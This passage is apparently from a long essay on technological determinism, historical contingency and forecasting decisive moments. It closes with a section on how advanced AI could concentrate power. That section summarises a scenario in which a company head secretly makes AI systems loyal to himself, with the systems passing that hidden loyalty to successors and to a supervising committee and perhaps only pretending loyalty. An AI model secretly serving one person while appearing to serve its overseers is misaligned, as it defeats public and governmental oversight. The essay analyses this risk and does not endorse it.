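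The main evidence is that people have often invented the same thing independently. In 1922, the American sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed 148 cases. According to AcaWiki's *Are Inventions Inevitable?*, they concluded that an invention is inevitable once its preconditions exist, although nobody can know of it in advance. In one example that Kelly (2010) quotes, at least six men claimed to have applied electricity to the railway, and Ogburn and Thomas asked whether the electric railway wasn't inevitable once railways and electric motors existed.

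Robert Merton, another American sociologist, argued in 1961 that all scientific discoveries are in principle multiple. The eighteenth-century chemist Henry Cavendish left many of his findings unpublished, and others later rediscovered them. Merton still thought geniuses were important. In *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science* (1963), he argued that one genius does the work of many lesser scientists, who would eventually have made the same discoveries between them.

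### The telephone and the transistor

On 14 February 1876, Alexander Graham Bell applied for a patent on the telephone, a few hours before Elisha Gray notified the same patent office of a telephone he hadn't finished. Both men had been trying to send several telegraph messages along one wire by giving each its own musical pitch, which is close to what is needed to send a voice. Bell's telephone did not transmit intelligible speech until March, when he used a liquid transmitter like the one Gray had described. Historians still argue about whether Bell had learned of Gray's design improperly. If he had, the case is a weaker example of independent invention.

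Even so, if Bell had given up in 1875, someone else would probably have sent speech down a wire within a few years. But it mattered who won. Western Union, the telegraph company that owned the rights to Gray's invention, fought Bell's company until they settled in 1879. Western Union then left the telephone business, and Bell's company and its successor, AT&T, dominated American telephony for most of the next century.

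The transistor fits the determinist view even better. In 1926, the physicist Julius Lilienfeld applied for a patent on a solid device that would amplify electrical signals. Potter (2025), in *How Common Is Multiple Invention?*, thinks Lilienfeld probably never built one, because the available materials weren't good enough. During the Second World War, engineers working on radar learned to make much purer germanium and silicon because they needed better crystal detectors. John Bardeen and Walter Brattain built a transistor at Bell Labs in December 1947. By the following summer, the German physicists Herbert Mataré and Heinrich Welker had independently built a similar device in Paris. Two teams had succeeded within months of each other after the idea had led nowhere for two decades. Governments had helped create the right conditions by paying for radar research, but they had done so without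 transistors in mind.

### What the lists leave out

Whether two people made the same invention depends on how broadly we describe it. Ogburn and Thomas named five claimants to the steamboat, including the Marquis de Jouffroy and Robert Fulton. Jouffroy's boat steamed up the Saône in 1783, while Fulton's began carrying paying passengers on the Hudson in 1807. The economist Jacob Schmookler complained in the 1960s that such lists treat a whole class of inventions as one particular invention. Even if steamboats were inevitable, people might not have been travelling on them by 1807.

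The inventors also have to be independent. Charles Goodyear and Thomas Hancock both developed ways to vulcanise rubber, but Hancock apparently started after obtaining a sample of Goodyear's rubber and working out how Goodyear had made it. Potter tried to exclude such cases when he examined about 190 important inventions from between 1800 and 1970. He found more than one attempt for 105 of them, counting workable descriptions such as Lilienfeld's, and more than one success or near-success for 72. He admits many of these classifications were matters of judgement.

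His list also contains only inventions that somebody made. Merton saw this limitation. Historians know who made a discovery, but usually not how many others worked on the same problem and failed.

The missing failures could make a large difference. Suppose that successes fall at random among possible inventions, like raindrops on paving stones, with an average of μ successes for each. The chance that nobody makes a given invention is then

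P(no success) = e^(−μ)

In Potter's sample, 38 per cent of the inventions had at least two successes or near-successes. Random successes would produce that share if the average number per possible invention (μ) were about 0.9. At that average, about 41 per cent of possible inventions would have gone unmade during the period. The psychologist Dean Simonton studied models of this kind in the 1970s. They are crude and probably underestimate how many people could have succeeded, because rivals often give up once somebody has won. Still, multiple invention can be common even when many possible inventions are missed.

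Merton also warned that a discovery may stop being inevitable if fewer people look for it. If 20 teams each have an independent 10 per cent chance of solving a problem within ten years, the chance that at least one succeeds is 88 per cent. With two teams, it is 19 per cent. A policy that ends most but not all of the work can therefore delay a discovery considerably.

### How often would somebody else have done it?

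Lists of famous cases can't show how common independent discovery is, because nobody compiled them from a complete set of discoveries. Structural biologists, who work out the shapes of proteins, almost have such a set, since they deposit nearly all their results in one database before publication. Clancy reports in *How common is independent discovery?* that separate teams were working on the same protein in 2.9 per cent of cases. A survey of scientists in 1966 implies a similar figure.

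If the chance that somebody else will make an ordinary discovery is 2 to 3 per cent a year, the chance that nobody does so in 20 years is between 54 and 67 per cent. Important problems attract more people, and if that raises the yearly chance to 10 per cent, the chance that nobody makes the discovery in 20 years falls to 12 per cent. Clancy concludes that the trunk of human knowledge is fairly robust while its branches and twigs are not. His figure of 10 per cent is an assumption, but other evidence points the same way. Papers on proteins that several teams had studied received about 26 citations in five years, against 17 for the others.

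Ideas are most likely to be missed when nobody sees their importance in advance. Even promising conditions can go unused for a long time. Potter, quoted on the blog (Roughly) Daily, says the scientific and technical ingredients of the maser, the forerunner of the laser, were available for decades before the physicist Charles Townes combined them.

Wars provide a better test, because they can keep two groups of scientists from learning about each other's work. After the First World War began, citations of papers from the enemy side fell by 85 per cent, and the subjects of the two sides' papers moved further apart each year until the war ended. They should have stayed similar if discoveries simply followed from the state of knowledge. During the Cold War, Soviet mathematicians developed whole fields that Americans hardly worked on. Persi Diaconis, a mathematician at Harvard, had been stuck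 on one problem for 20 years when he asked a Soviet colleague for help and learned that Soviet mathematicians had done a great deal of work on such problems. But Clancy notes that the end of this isolation had no obvious large effect on the quality of American mathematics, perhaps because both sides had already made the most important discoveries.

### Do machines make history?

The American economist Robert Heilbroner made the best-known case for moderate determinism in *Do Machines Make History?* (1967). He began with Marx's remark that the hand-mill produces a society of feudal lords and the steam-mill a society of industrial capitalists. The remark contains two claims, that technologies appear in a fixed order and that each one requires a certain kind of society.

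He supported the first claim by pointing to simultaneous invention, the lack of great leaps ahead of existing knowledge, and the success of some technological forecasts. People can't build a power station before they understand electricity, or a good steam engine until metalworkers can make a piston that fits its cylinder. For the second claim, he argued that machinery determines much of what workers do and how managers have to organise them. In a steam-powered factory, people have to arrive at the same time and somebody has to supervise them.

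Heilbroner then qualified both claims. Societies decide how much to spend on research and what to reward, so they influence the direction of invention. He also thought that technology had its greatest power over society after capitalism had freed technical change and before governments had learned to control it. His argument about the order of development is convincing, but it doesn't establish when each invention had to appear. Steam engines had to come after metalworkers, but the first one could have been built a century later than it was. The claim about society is weaker, since capitalist and communist countries ran very similar steel mills. According to The Frailest Thing's *Does Technology Drive History?*, the political scientist Bruce Bimber later concluded that a theory of strict laws leading from technology to society would be implausible.

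In *The Social Construction of Facts and Artefacts*, Pinch and Bijker (1984) challenged the idea that designs win on technical merit. Their main example is the bicycle. In the 1870s, sporting young men liked the high-wheeled bicycle because it was fast and a little dangerous, while women and older riders had good reason to regard it as unsafe. Pinch and Bijker call this *interpretative flexibility*, meaning that different groups see different problems in the same object and so want different solutions.

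John Boyd Dunlop introduced his air-filled tyre in 1888 to reduce vibration. Many engineers thought it impractical, and racing cyclists weren't much bothered by vibration. Then riders with air tyres began to win races, and the tyre became popular for its speed. By the late 1890s, manufacturers had largely settled on the low bicycle with a diamond-shaped frame, two equal wheels and air tyres. Pinch and Bijker call the end of such a dispute *closure*.

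The cycling historian Nick Clayton later disputed their evidence. The case also partly supports determinism, because although cyclists' wishes determined which qualities counted, physics made air tyres faster. Nor does it show that people could easily have ended up without bicycles.

The British historian David Edgerton thinks this debate pays too much attention to invention. In *The Shock of the Old* (2006), he argues that historians should study which technologies people use. The German army that invaded the Soviet Union in 1941 had modern tanks but also more than 600,000 horses. Most inventions find no lasting use, and old techniques can spread long after newer ones appear. Edgerton adds that a widely used technology may make little difference if people had a good alternative. His focus on use leaves more to human decisions than simultaneous invention suggests, because governments can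 refuse to buy, license or permit a machine that several people have invented.

### Two decisions to stop

Supersonic airliners are one example. In March 1971, the US Senate voted 51–46 against further funding for an American one, partly because of its cost and noise, and Boeing abandoned the project. In 1973, the government banned civil aircraft from flying faster than sound over the United States. Britain and France continued with Concorde, which carried passengers from 1976 to 2003, while the Soviet Tupolev Tu-144 carried them for only about seven months. No airline has flown faster than sound since Concorde retired. In June 2025, President Trump ordered regulators to repeal the 52-year-old US ban.

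Three senators could have reversed the 1971 Senate vote, but they probably couldn't have made supersonic travel common. In January 1973, before the ban took effect, Pan Am and TWA gave up their options to buy Concorde, and fuel prices rose steeply that autumn. Only British Airways and Air France bought Concorde. The ban did more lasting harm to the technology than the vote did, because it closed routes such as New York to Los Angeles to any later supersonic aircraft.

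Biological weapons had a very different history. On 25 November 1969, President Nixon renounced them, and the United States destroyed its stocks over the next few years. A treaty banning the weapons opened for signature in 1972. No American president has publicly reversed Nixon's decision in the more than 55 years since he made it. The Soviet Union signed the treaty and then secretly expanded its own programme, which came to employ tens of thousands of people. In 1979, anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Boris Yeltsin, the Russian president, admitted in 1992 that the programme had continued and ordered it to end. The US government still accuses Russia of running a biological weapons programme, which Russia denies.

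Nixon's decision therefore changed what the United States did for half a century, but it didn't stop the Soviet program. It was also fairly easy to make, since his advisers thought that biological weapons added little for a country that had nuclear ones. A government would find it much harder to give up something it considered essential.

People often mention Japan as a more dramatic case, but it is doubtful that Japan abandoned the gun. Portuguese traders brought guns there in 1543, and Japanese smiths were soon making them in large numbers. In *Giving Up the Gun* (1979), the American writer Noel Perrin argued that Japan's rulers then restricted gunmaking and that its warriors went back to the sword for more than two centuries. Historians have disputed much of this. Lords kept guns in their arsenals, schools went on teaching gunnery, and farmers used many guns to protect crops from animals.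 Large wars had mostly ended by 1615, apart from a major rebellion in 1637–38, so armies had little reason to improve their weapons. The government did control guns, and Japanese firearms fell behind European ones, but peace may explain the slow progress better than any decision about guns.

### When people believe it is inevitable

Some people who expect advanced AI to transform society draw on a particular history of technology. Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, call them transformationalists and their opponents skeptics. The two political scientists, both at Georgetown University, argue that the camps differ mainly over three questions that technical knowledge can't settle. Can intelligence exist outside biology, and could we recognise it? How far back should forecasters look for trends? And will innovation speed up, continue steadily or stall?

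On the last question, they imagine a race between innovations and *bottlenecks*, the obstacles that each new stage of technology has to overcome. Progress accelerates if innovations grow faster than bottlenecks, and slows down if bottlenecks grow faster. The inventor Ray Kurzweil expects acceleration. He accepts that any one technology follows an S-curve, growing quickly and then levelling off, but thinks new technologies will keep replacing old ones so that overall growth stays exponential. The forecaster Theodore Modis thinks overall growth will level off too.

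Both kinds of curve have produced bad forecasts. In 1909, the American historian Henry Adams extended a trend that began with coal production and predicted that progress would become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. Modis fitted an S-curve to American internet use in 2005 and expected it to level off at about 72 per cent of the population. By the time Fisher and Severini wrote, the figure was about 92 per cent.

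Fisher and Severini are right that past trends can't show what must happen over a century. They go too far if they mean that disagreement about AI is hardly technical, because tests of what systems can do provide evidence about the next few years. Their more important point is that belief in inevitability encourages competition. The computer scientist Vernor Vinge argued in 1993 that the advantages of superintelligence would drive people to compete to build it first. Fisher and Severini reply that if such systems become inevitable, it will be largely because enough powerful competitors thought they were.

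A small model, which is not in their paper, shows how this could happen. Suppose a developer thinks that building a certain machine would cause harm H, and that letting a rival build it first would cost a further L. If the developer stops, there is a chance *q* that the rival builds it anyway. The developer will go on if

qL > (1 − q)H

If H and L are equal, the developer continues when *q* is above a half. Two developers who each put *q* at 60 per cent will both continue, and each will take the other's work as proof that they were right. If each had put it at 40 per cent, both would have stopped, even though the machine would be the same.

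Fisher and Severini don't measure how strongly such beliefs influence real companies, but the atomic bomb is a well-known precedent. Many scientists joined the American project because they feared that Germany would build one first, although Germany had given up any serious attempt by 1942. When the physicist Joseph Rotblat learned this in late 1944, he left the project, but nearly all his colleagues stayed.

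### Whether, when, by whom and in what form

A decision rarely determines whether the world gets a technology that many people want and several groups could build. It is more likely to do so when the technology needs a lot of public money and has few possible buyers, as supersonic airliners did. Even then, it usually works by keeping people from using the technology, since they still know how to make it.

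*When* a technology arrives is easier to change, and the delay depends on who stops. Suppose the teams working on a technology have a combined 20 per cent chance of success each year, so that the average wait is five years. If a team responsible for a fifth of that chance gives up, the average wait rises to about six years and three months. If the team accounted for half, it rises to ten years. This assumes that the remaining teams don't work harder and didn't depend on the lost team's results. The leader in a field can therefore cause a much longer delay by stopping than one competitor among many can.

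Decisions have more influence over who controls a technology and what form it takes than over whether it arrives. In the early 1950s, Admiral Hyman Rickover chose a reactor cooled by pressurised water for the US Navy's first nuclear submarine. His team then adapted the design for the country's first full-scale civilian nuclear power station, which opened at Shippingport, Pennsylvania, in 1957. The economist Robin Cowan argued in 1990 that this early lead and government support helped water-cooled reactors outcompete designs that might have been better. France dropped its own gas-cooled design for American water-cooled reactors in 1969, and most of the world's power reactors now use pressurised water. Several countries were already working on nuclear power, so it would almost certainly have come without Rickover, though perhaps with different reactors.

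## Can a turning point be recognised before it is past?

When Rickover chose a reactor for a submarine in the early 1950s, nobody could have known how many power stations would copy it. Arthur Danto thought everyone who lives through history is in this position. Even the ideal chronicler he imagined, who records everything the moment it happens, including what goes on in other people's minds, can't tell which events will turn out to matter.

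One of Danto's examples was the Italian poet Petrarch, who climbed Mont Ventoux in Provence in 1336. Later historians credited him with opening the Renaissance. The chronicler could record every step of the climb and everything Petrarch thought at the top, but not the opening of the Renaissance, because that depended on what scholars, painters and princes did over the next two hundred years. Although research normally helps people explain an event, *What did Danto show?* points out that further research in 1336 would not have helped the chronicler with this.

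Danto was arguing against grand theories that claim to know the whole course of history, a target that *Danto's Dialectic* examines. His argument is weaker against a forecaster who deals in probabilities. In 1618 the chronicler couldn't know that a war would last thirty years, but he might have judged a long war likely from the number of rulers with a stake in Bohemia. Whether people can forecast an event also depends heavily on how precise the forecast has to be. Louis Mink observed that people may predict that a famine will cause migration but not how many will leave, when, or where they will go. We can't tell from Danto's argument how good such forecasts can be, so we need records of what people expected.

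### Two million cables

Some events, such as the fall of the Berlin Wall, struck people as historic at once and still do. But people use the phrase "historic moment" very freely. In *Predicting history*, Risi, Sharma and colleagues (2019) found more than 100 uses of it a month with a simple web search, and they looked for a way to test such judgements.

Ideally, one team of experts would rate every event as it happened, and another would rate the same events decades later. Risi and colleagues found a substitute in the US State Department's archives, which hold 1,952,029 diplomatic cables from 1973 to 1979. Decades later, the department's official historians chose 1,723 of them, fewer than one in a thousand, for *Foreign Relations of the United States*. By law, the series must give a thorough and accurate account of American foreign policy.

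The researchers measured what people thought at the time using 22 kinds of label on the cables, such as the level of secrecy or the code word "Cherokee", which marked a cable for the president or the secretary of state. Historians on the project gave each label a weight, and a cable's score was the sum of its labels' weights. The researchers then tested whether high-scoring cables were the ones the official historians chose.

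Two measures describe how well such a test works. *Precision* is the share of flagged cables that the historians later chose. *Recall* is the share of the chosen cables that the test had flagged. Flagging everything gives perfect recall and terrible precision, so researchers often combine the two in a single score:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

F1 runs from 0 to 1 and is low if either measure is low. The diplomats' labels scored 0.86 when the researchers mixed the chosen cables with an equal number of others. The score fell to 0.33 with 50 other cables for every chosen one, to 0.24 with 100, and to 0.05 on the full set, which had 1,132 for every chosen one.

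The labels were no less informative in the full set, but it contained far more unimportant cables that could be flagged by mistake. Suppose a test catches 86 per cent of the important cables and wrongly flags 14 per cent of the others. In the balanced set, 86 per cent of its flags are right. In the full set, it flags about 1,480 important cables and 273,000 unimportant ones, so only about one flag in 185 is right. Forecasts of war can look more accurate than they are for the same reason. *Catching the trigger*, a study by HCSS, a research institute in The Hague, lists the artificial balance of war and peace in its test cases among its model's weaknesses.

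Risi and colleagues then built a rough imitation of Danto's chronicler. They trained a machine-learning model on both the text and the labels of the cables from 1973–78, and gave it the cables from 1979. The official historians had chosen 168 of that year's roughly 322,000 cables.

| Cables of 1979 | Diplomats' labels | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, and later chosen | 17 | 27 |
| Flagged, but not chosen | 753 | 173 |
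| Chosen, but not flagged | 151 | 141 |
| Precision | 2.2% | 13.5% |
| Recall | 10.1% | 16.1% |

The model's F1 was about 0.14, four times the score of the labels alone on the same cables. That is still poor, although a cable the model flagged was about 260 times more likely than a randomly picked cable to be one the historians chose. Its misses are more instructive than its false alarms. It gave one of its lowest scores to an unclassified administrative message about the State Department's policy of not hiring gay people. The historians chose that cable because the gay rights movement later made it interesting.

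Cables are only a rough substitute for events. A single negotiation could fill hundreds of them, and the historians had room for only a few, so some of the model's false alarms may not have been mistakes. Of the 173 false alarms, 83 concerned the same subjects as the cables it identified correctly, and counting those 83 as correct would raise F1 to 0.24. The labels are also a doubtful measure of what diplomats thought historic, since diplomats marked a cable urgent because somebody had to read it that night. The official historians chose documents that explain American policy, which may include a good record of talks that changed nothing.

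The model also falls well short of the chronicler. It had no information about the world outside the cables, so its failure doesn't prove that a better-informed observer would have failed. But it was trained on choices that historians made decades later about the cables of 1973–78, which gave it some hindsight that nobody had in 1979 about which subjects would matter.

History Lab's *Machine Made History* describes a related experiment that compared a historian's judgement with the volume of cable traffic. Researchers at Columbia University searched 1.7 million cables from 1973–77 for sudden bursts of traffic on one country or subject. They discarded the two largest bursts, which came from routine labels for visas and transport. They asked Daniel Sargent, a historian of American foreign policy, to list the period's most important events before he saw their list.

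The computer's top ten and Sargent's shared only about three items, including the Arab-Israeli war of October 1973. Sargent ranked the struggle for power in China after Mao's death seventh, though he noted that it "barely registered with Americans at the time". The fall of South Vietnam came fourth on the computer's list but 31st on Sargent's, because he thought the outcome was inevitable by then. Diplomats write a great deal about the dramatic end of a war, even when nobody can change the result any longer.

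### Investors before a war

Historians have used the prices of government bonds to find out how likely people thought a war was, because investors lose money if they misjudge a danger, while diplomats lose nothing by marking too many cables urgent. When investors fear that a war will stop a government from paying its debts, they sell its bonds, and the price falls.

Investors knew what was at stake before 1914. Ferguson's (2005) working paper on the London bond market quotes editors of *The Economist* who thought it obvious that a great European war would be disastrous for finance. Yet according to MoneyWeek's *Prepare for financial meltdown*, stock and bond markets hardly moved when Franz Ferdinand died on 28 June, and investors became alarmed only when Austria-Hungary made its demands on Serbia more than three weeks later. The London Stock Exchange closed on 31 July and stayed shut until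 January.

In the published version of his paper, Ferguson (2006) finds that political events moved London bond prices much less between 1881 and 1914 than in the previous forty years. He later suggested, in *Earning from History* (2008), that plentiful money had lulled investors into a false sense of security before the war. He may be right, but a small price movement doesn't prove complacency. If a war would cut a bond's value by 20 per cent, and the news from Sarajevo raised the chance of war by 5 percentage points, the price should have fallen by only 1 per cent. Investors had seen several crises pass without a general war, so an estimate of 5 points would not have been foolish.

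Chadefaux (2017), in *Market anticipations of conflict onsets*, studied bond yields around wars between and within states from 1816 to 2007. Investors tended to underestimate the risk before a war and react with surprise once it began, and they did not get better at this over the two centuries. Chadefaux's partial explanation is that people who see a war coming may act to prevent it. When they succeed, the warning looks like a false alarm, and the wars that do break out are disproportionately ones that few people expected.

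Rexer, Kapstein and Rivera (2023), in *Pricing Conflict Risk*, object that a fall in prices after a war begins does not show that investors had misjudged the risk. Suppose ten crises each have a 20 per cent chance of ending in war, and investors price all ten correctly. Two end in war, and prices drop sharply both times when the fighting starts. Anyone who studied only those two would conclude that investors had underestimated the risk.

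Their own evidence, from 313 outbreaks of fighting in 44 countries between 2004 and 2020, still shows that investors were slow to recognise even conflicts that had already begun. Bond prices did not generally fall before the fighting started. By their estimate, prices at first reflected only 14 per cent of the effect that a conflict with government forces should have had, and about three-quarters after 15 days.

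Other evidence suggests that people can sometimes see a crisis coming. *Using Markets to Measure Pre-War Threat Assessments* (2006) finds that investors in the Nordic countries saw the risk of war rising before the Second World War, although historians had long claimed that hardly anybody there noticed. Government officials may know even more than investors. In *Public and Private Information in International Crises*, Boussalis, Chadefaux and colleagues (2022) used French diplomatic cables from 1871 to 1914 to forecast when France would enter a military dispute. The cables greatly improved forecasts based on financial markets, the press and other public information. A few officials may therefore foresee some events that surprise the public.

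### How far ahead can experts see?

Philip Tetlock, who ran the experiment on the Cuban missile crisis, also spent almost twenty years collecting forecasts from experts. His *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) covers 284 people who advised or commented on politics and economics for a living. They estimated more than 80,000 probabilities, usually that something would increase, decrease or stay much the same. On average, they did little better than someone who gave every outcome the same probability, and worse than simple rules that extended recent trends. Experts who drew on many ideas did better than those who explained everything with one.

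Tetlock later found people who forecast much better. His team won a forecasting tournament that a US intelligence research agency ran from 2011 to 2015, and the team's best amateurs were consistently accurate. But most of the questions closed within a year, which is a short time for judging whether a decision will have lasting effects.

In *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics* (2023), Tetlock and three colleagues examine forecasts over a much longer period, using estimates that experts made in 1988 and 1997 for up to 25 years ahead. Specialists forecast the spread of nuclear weapons better than generalists did, but they did no better on changes to national borders. One likely reason is that a bomb programme takes years and needs large installations, while a border can move within weeks of a government's collapse. Even a good forecast of this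 kind needn't identify a decisive moment. For example, an expert could have given a country a 30 per cent chance of having the bomb by 2013 without knowing which meeting would settle the matter.

Researchers who forecast armed conflict have a similar difficulty. According to The National's *Did AI predict the Wagner rebellion* (2023), they are getting better at predicting where it will break out but still struggle to predict when. Wars in countries that have been at peace are especially hard to predict. Chadefaux and Schincariol (2025) find that models using only recent violence do as well as complicated ones, or better. These models work because a country with fighting this month will probably have fighting next month. They can score well overall and still miss the start of a new war, because there is no recent violence to predict it from.

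### Eight copies of one market

When a forecast fails, it is hard to tell whether the forecaster was careless or the outcome could have gone either way. To find out, someone would have to run the same piece of history several times. Salganik, Dodds and Watts did this on a small scale in the Music Lab experiment, reported in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (2006).

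They set up a website where 14,341 people could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands and download any they liked. Some participants saw only the names of the songs and bands, so their downloads showed what people chose on their own. The site randomly assigned each of the rest to one of eight separate "worlds", where they could also see how often others in their world had downloaded each song. Every world had the same songs and began with no downloads.

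Different songs became hits in different worlds. "Lockdown", by the band 52metro, ranked 26th among people who chose on their own, but it came first in one world and 40th in another. The researchers measured this unpredictability by averaging the differences in each song's share of downloads between every pair of worlds. When they made other people's choices more conspicuous by listing the songs in order of popularity, the gap between hits and failures grew, and so did the differences between worlds.

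A forecaster who knew every song and every listener's taste would still have had trouble naming the winners. But they could have predicted that every world would have a few big hits, and that these would be bigger than if people had chosen alone. The best songs also rarely did badly, and the worst rarely did well. As in Pólya's urn, early downloads affected the outcome more than later ones.

*Leading the Herd Astray* reports a later experiment with 12,207 participants, in which researchers reversed the download counts so that unpopular songs appeared popular. For most songs, the false popularity became real. So although nobody could forecast the outcome in an undisturbed market, people who controlled the displayed counts could more easily influence it.

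The songs were free, none had a large advertising budget, and nobody had much reason to resist the majority's choice. The experiment is therefore a better model of fashions than of wars or constitutions. But it does show that when people copy one another, someone who knew the starting conditions perfectly could still be unable to predict the result.

### Forks with a date and forks without one

Decisive moments may still be possible to forecast even if history is contingent. A forecaster might predict that such a moment is coming, when it will come, or which way events will then go, and contingency affects these forecasts differently.

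The result of the 2000 American presidential election was extremely contingent, but its timing was about as foreseeable as that of any political event can be. American law fixes the date of a presidential election far in advance, so in 1990 anyone could have worked out that Americans would choose a president on 7 November 2000. Nobody could have known then that the result would depend on an official margin of 537 votes in Florida.

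People often knew that a royal succession would bring a turning point, but not when. Soon after the inbred and sickly Charles II of Spain came to the throne in 1665, other rulers were planning for his death, though they could not predict its date or what would follow. Louis XIV of France and the Emperor Leopold secretly agreed in 1668 how to divide his possessions if he left no heir. Charles lived for another 32 years. In 1698 Louis and William III of England settled on a Bavarian prince as the main heir, but the boy died a few months later, aged six. They signed another treaty in 1700. That October, Charles made a will that left everything to Louis's grandson, and on 1 November he died. Louis accepted the will, and by 1702 much of western Europe was at war over it.

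In *1914 and 2020*, Ferguson (2020) notes that the First World War surprised most people despite many warnings that such a disaster was likely. The warnings were about a general danger, and nobody had identified the day of the Sarajevo assassination as a turning point in advance.

A short calculation helps explain the difference. Suppose that a moment goes one way with probability p, and that a later outcome then has probability a. If the moment goes the other way, the outcome has probability b. On average, learning which way it went should move a forecast of the outcome by

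2p(1 − p) × |a − b|

If an election is evenly matched and the winner changes the chance of some later outcome by 40 percentage points, the result should move a forecast of that outcome by 20 points, so it makes sense to watch the election closely. If a royal visit has a one in a thousand chance of an assassination that would raise the chance of war by 80 points, learning how the visit went should move a forecast of war by only 0.16 points on average. These figures are invented, but Europe's royal families made a great many public appearances, and the one that ended in the shooting looked like all the others beforehand.

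By this measure, a fork deserves little attention when its outcome is almost certain and most when p is a half, which is also when the outcome is hardest to predict. So a forecaster who identifies a decisive election but can't name the winner hasn't failed.

People can also recognise a dangerous period after it has begun but before it is over. Rao (2026) points out in *Revenge of the Experts* that the chance of war between two countries picked at random is almost nil, so it is useless as a starting point for estimating the risk once troops are moving. A better guide is earlier crises in which leaders saw a serious threat, had little time and faced a real chance of fighting. Since 1945, 17 per cent of such crises have led to full-scale war. About 61 per cent of crises that began with violence led to serious clashes or war, compared with 19 per cent of those that began with a non-violent military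 move such as a mobilisation.

Someone who predicted war at the start of every crisis would therefore be wrong five times out of six, but might still be right to call each crisis a fork. Leaders in many of the crises that ended peacefully may have had a real choice, as the Finnish president did in 1932. People could recognise Vienna's ultimatum of July 1914 as a fork at the time, even though they had missed the one at Sarajevo.

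### If any small event might matter

Forecasters can watch elections, ailing kings and international crises because they know what kinds of event tend to matter. If almost anything could matter, it would be much harder to know what to watch. Two articles published together in *History and Theory* in 1991, by the philosopher George Reisch and by Deirdre McCloskey, considered this possibility. Both drew on the mathematics of chaos, which describes systems in which tiny differences grow very quickly.

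If a difference doubles every d years, then after t years it has grown from δ₀ to

δ = δ₀ × 2^(t/d)

Suppose a forecaster's picture of the present is wrong by a tenth of one per cent and the error doubles every year. After seven years, the forecast is wrong by almost 13 per cent. Measuring the present a thousand times more accurately would delay this by only ten years. The ideal chronicler would escape the problem if his record were perfectly exact and he also knew the laws, but no real observer could come close to that.

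Reisch concluded that historians can't explain a distant result by applying general laws to its remote beginnings. They have to trace the events in between in short steps, as a narrative does, so that errors have little time to grow. McCloskey's conclusion was more troubling for storytellers. If history works like the old rhyme in which a kingdom falls for want of a horseshoe nail, historians would have no way to find the decisive moment even afterwards. Any of countless events could have been the one that mattered, and it may have been too small for anybody to record.

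The philosophers Paul Roth and Thomas Ryckman replied in 1995 that chaos is a property of certain equations and that nobody has equations for history. That is a fair objection to treating chaos as a finding about the past, and it leaves the comparison little more than suggestive. Even at face value, the comparison gives little support to a plot that turns on one decisive moment. If any small event might change everything, outcomes depend on millions of people rather than a few, and nobody can pick out the important moments in advance.

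Some forecasts are still possible in a chaotic system. Nobody can forecast the weather in Paris on a given day next July, but it will very probably be warmer than in January. Meteorologists can also tell when the weather is unusually hard to predict. They run the same model dozens of times from slightly different starting points. If the runs stay close together for a week, the forecast is fairly safe. If they soon spread apart, a small disturbance could make a large difference, although meteorologists can't say which one will.

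Political forecasters have no such model to run. Their closest substitute is disagreement among well-informed people, which may suggest that a situation could go either way. This is a much cruder guide, because people who read the same newspapers can all be calm for the same mistaken reason.

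## Could advanced AI make single decisions matter more than in the past?

Almost all the historical evidence comes from societies in which rulers needed many people to work, fight and keep records. Those people could refuse, rivals could often catch up with whoever was ahead, and whatever a ruler built eventually broke down. Some writers on AI expect advanced systems to weaken or remove these three limits on rulers' power. If they are right, the past may be a poor guide to how much one decision can settle.

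### Power without helpers

On 13 March 1920, soldiers whom the German government had ordered to disband marched into Berlin and installed the right-wing official Wolfgang Kapp as chancellor. The elected government fled, but workers went on strike, senior civil servants ignored Kapp's orders, and the central bank refused him money. He gave up after four days.

Someone plotting to seize power might not need the consent of clerks, programmers and soldiers if AI systems could do their work. In an October 2025 post for the AI Futures Project, Alex Kastner imagines the head of a leading AI company secretly making its systems loyal to himself. Those systems build their successors and pass the loyalty on. The government later creates a committee to supervise the company, but by then the systems that advise the committee and carry out its decisions are loyal to the company's head. The project team's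 guesses for the chance that a chief executive uses AI to become a dictator range from 2 to 20 per cent, assuming that AI systems don't take over themselves.

A plot that needs fewer people is less likely to meet a refusal. Suppose a plot needs 20 people and each has an independent 90 per cent chance of going along with it. The chance that they all do is 0.9²⁰, or about 12 per cent. If machines replace all but three of them, the chance rises to about 73 per cent.

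This mechanism mainly strengthens concentration. It probably strengthens sensitivity too, since the studies of leaders who died in office suggest that individuals matter most where few people can stop them. But it makes foreseeability less likely, because in Kastner's story the decisive choice happens in secret, before the committee that everyone watches exists.

Kastner states the story's assumptions openly. Developers have to know how to give AI systems the goals they intend, yet nobody can reliably check which goals a system has, and he admits that these two assumptions are in some tension. One company has to be well ahead, since it is harder to act against a government and the public when rivals have systems nearly as good. The chief executive has to want to rule and be willing to take an enormous gamble, because nobody could tell from outside whether a system was loyal or only pretending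 to be. Kastner thinks a sufficiently worried government could prevent this by supervising everyone in the company, including its head.

One reader of the post *How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world* doubted that subtle political manipulation could make success more than about ten times as likely. That would raise a chance of one in a thousand to only about one in a hundred. The reader had little confidence in this estimate, and nobody has good evidence for a better one. Physical work is another limit, because systems that can write software but can't repair a power line would replace only some of a ruler's helpers, and the rest could still go on strike.

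### What a small lead is worth

AI systems that do AI research might also make it harder for rivals to catch up. If each generation of systems speeds up work on the next, the result could be what researchers call an *intelligence explosion*. Suppose that two developers improve at the same rate, that capability on some measure doubles every D months, and that one developer is L months ahead. The leader's systems are then better by a factor of

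2^(L/D)

If AI capability doubles every year, a developer with a two-month lead has systems about 12 per cent more capable than its nearest rival's. If automated research cuts the doubling time to one month, the same lead makes its systems four times as capable. A minor event that gave one developer those two months, such as a delayed shipment of chips to its rival, could then matter much more than it does now. That would strengthen both sensitivity and concentration.

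It would not establish persistence, because the second developer reaches the same level two months later. The leader has to use those two months to stop its rival or put itself beyond the rival's reach. The calculation also assumes that the rival can't steal or copy the leader's work, that chip shortages and slow experiments don't hold research back, and that a higher score on the measure brings real power.

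The atomic bomb shows that a country with a lead large enough to be decisive may still be unable or unwilling to use it. The United States was the only country with the bomb from 1945 until the Soviet Union tested one in August 1949. Four years is a very long lead, but the Americans had few bombs at first and little wish for another war, and they didn't use their monopoly to stop the Soviet programme.

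### Goals that don't wear out

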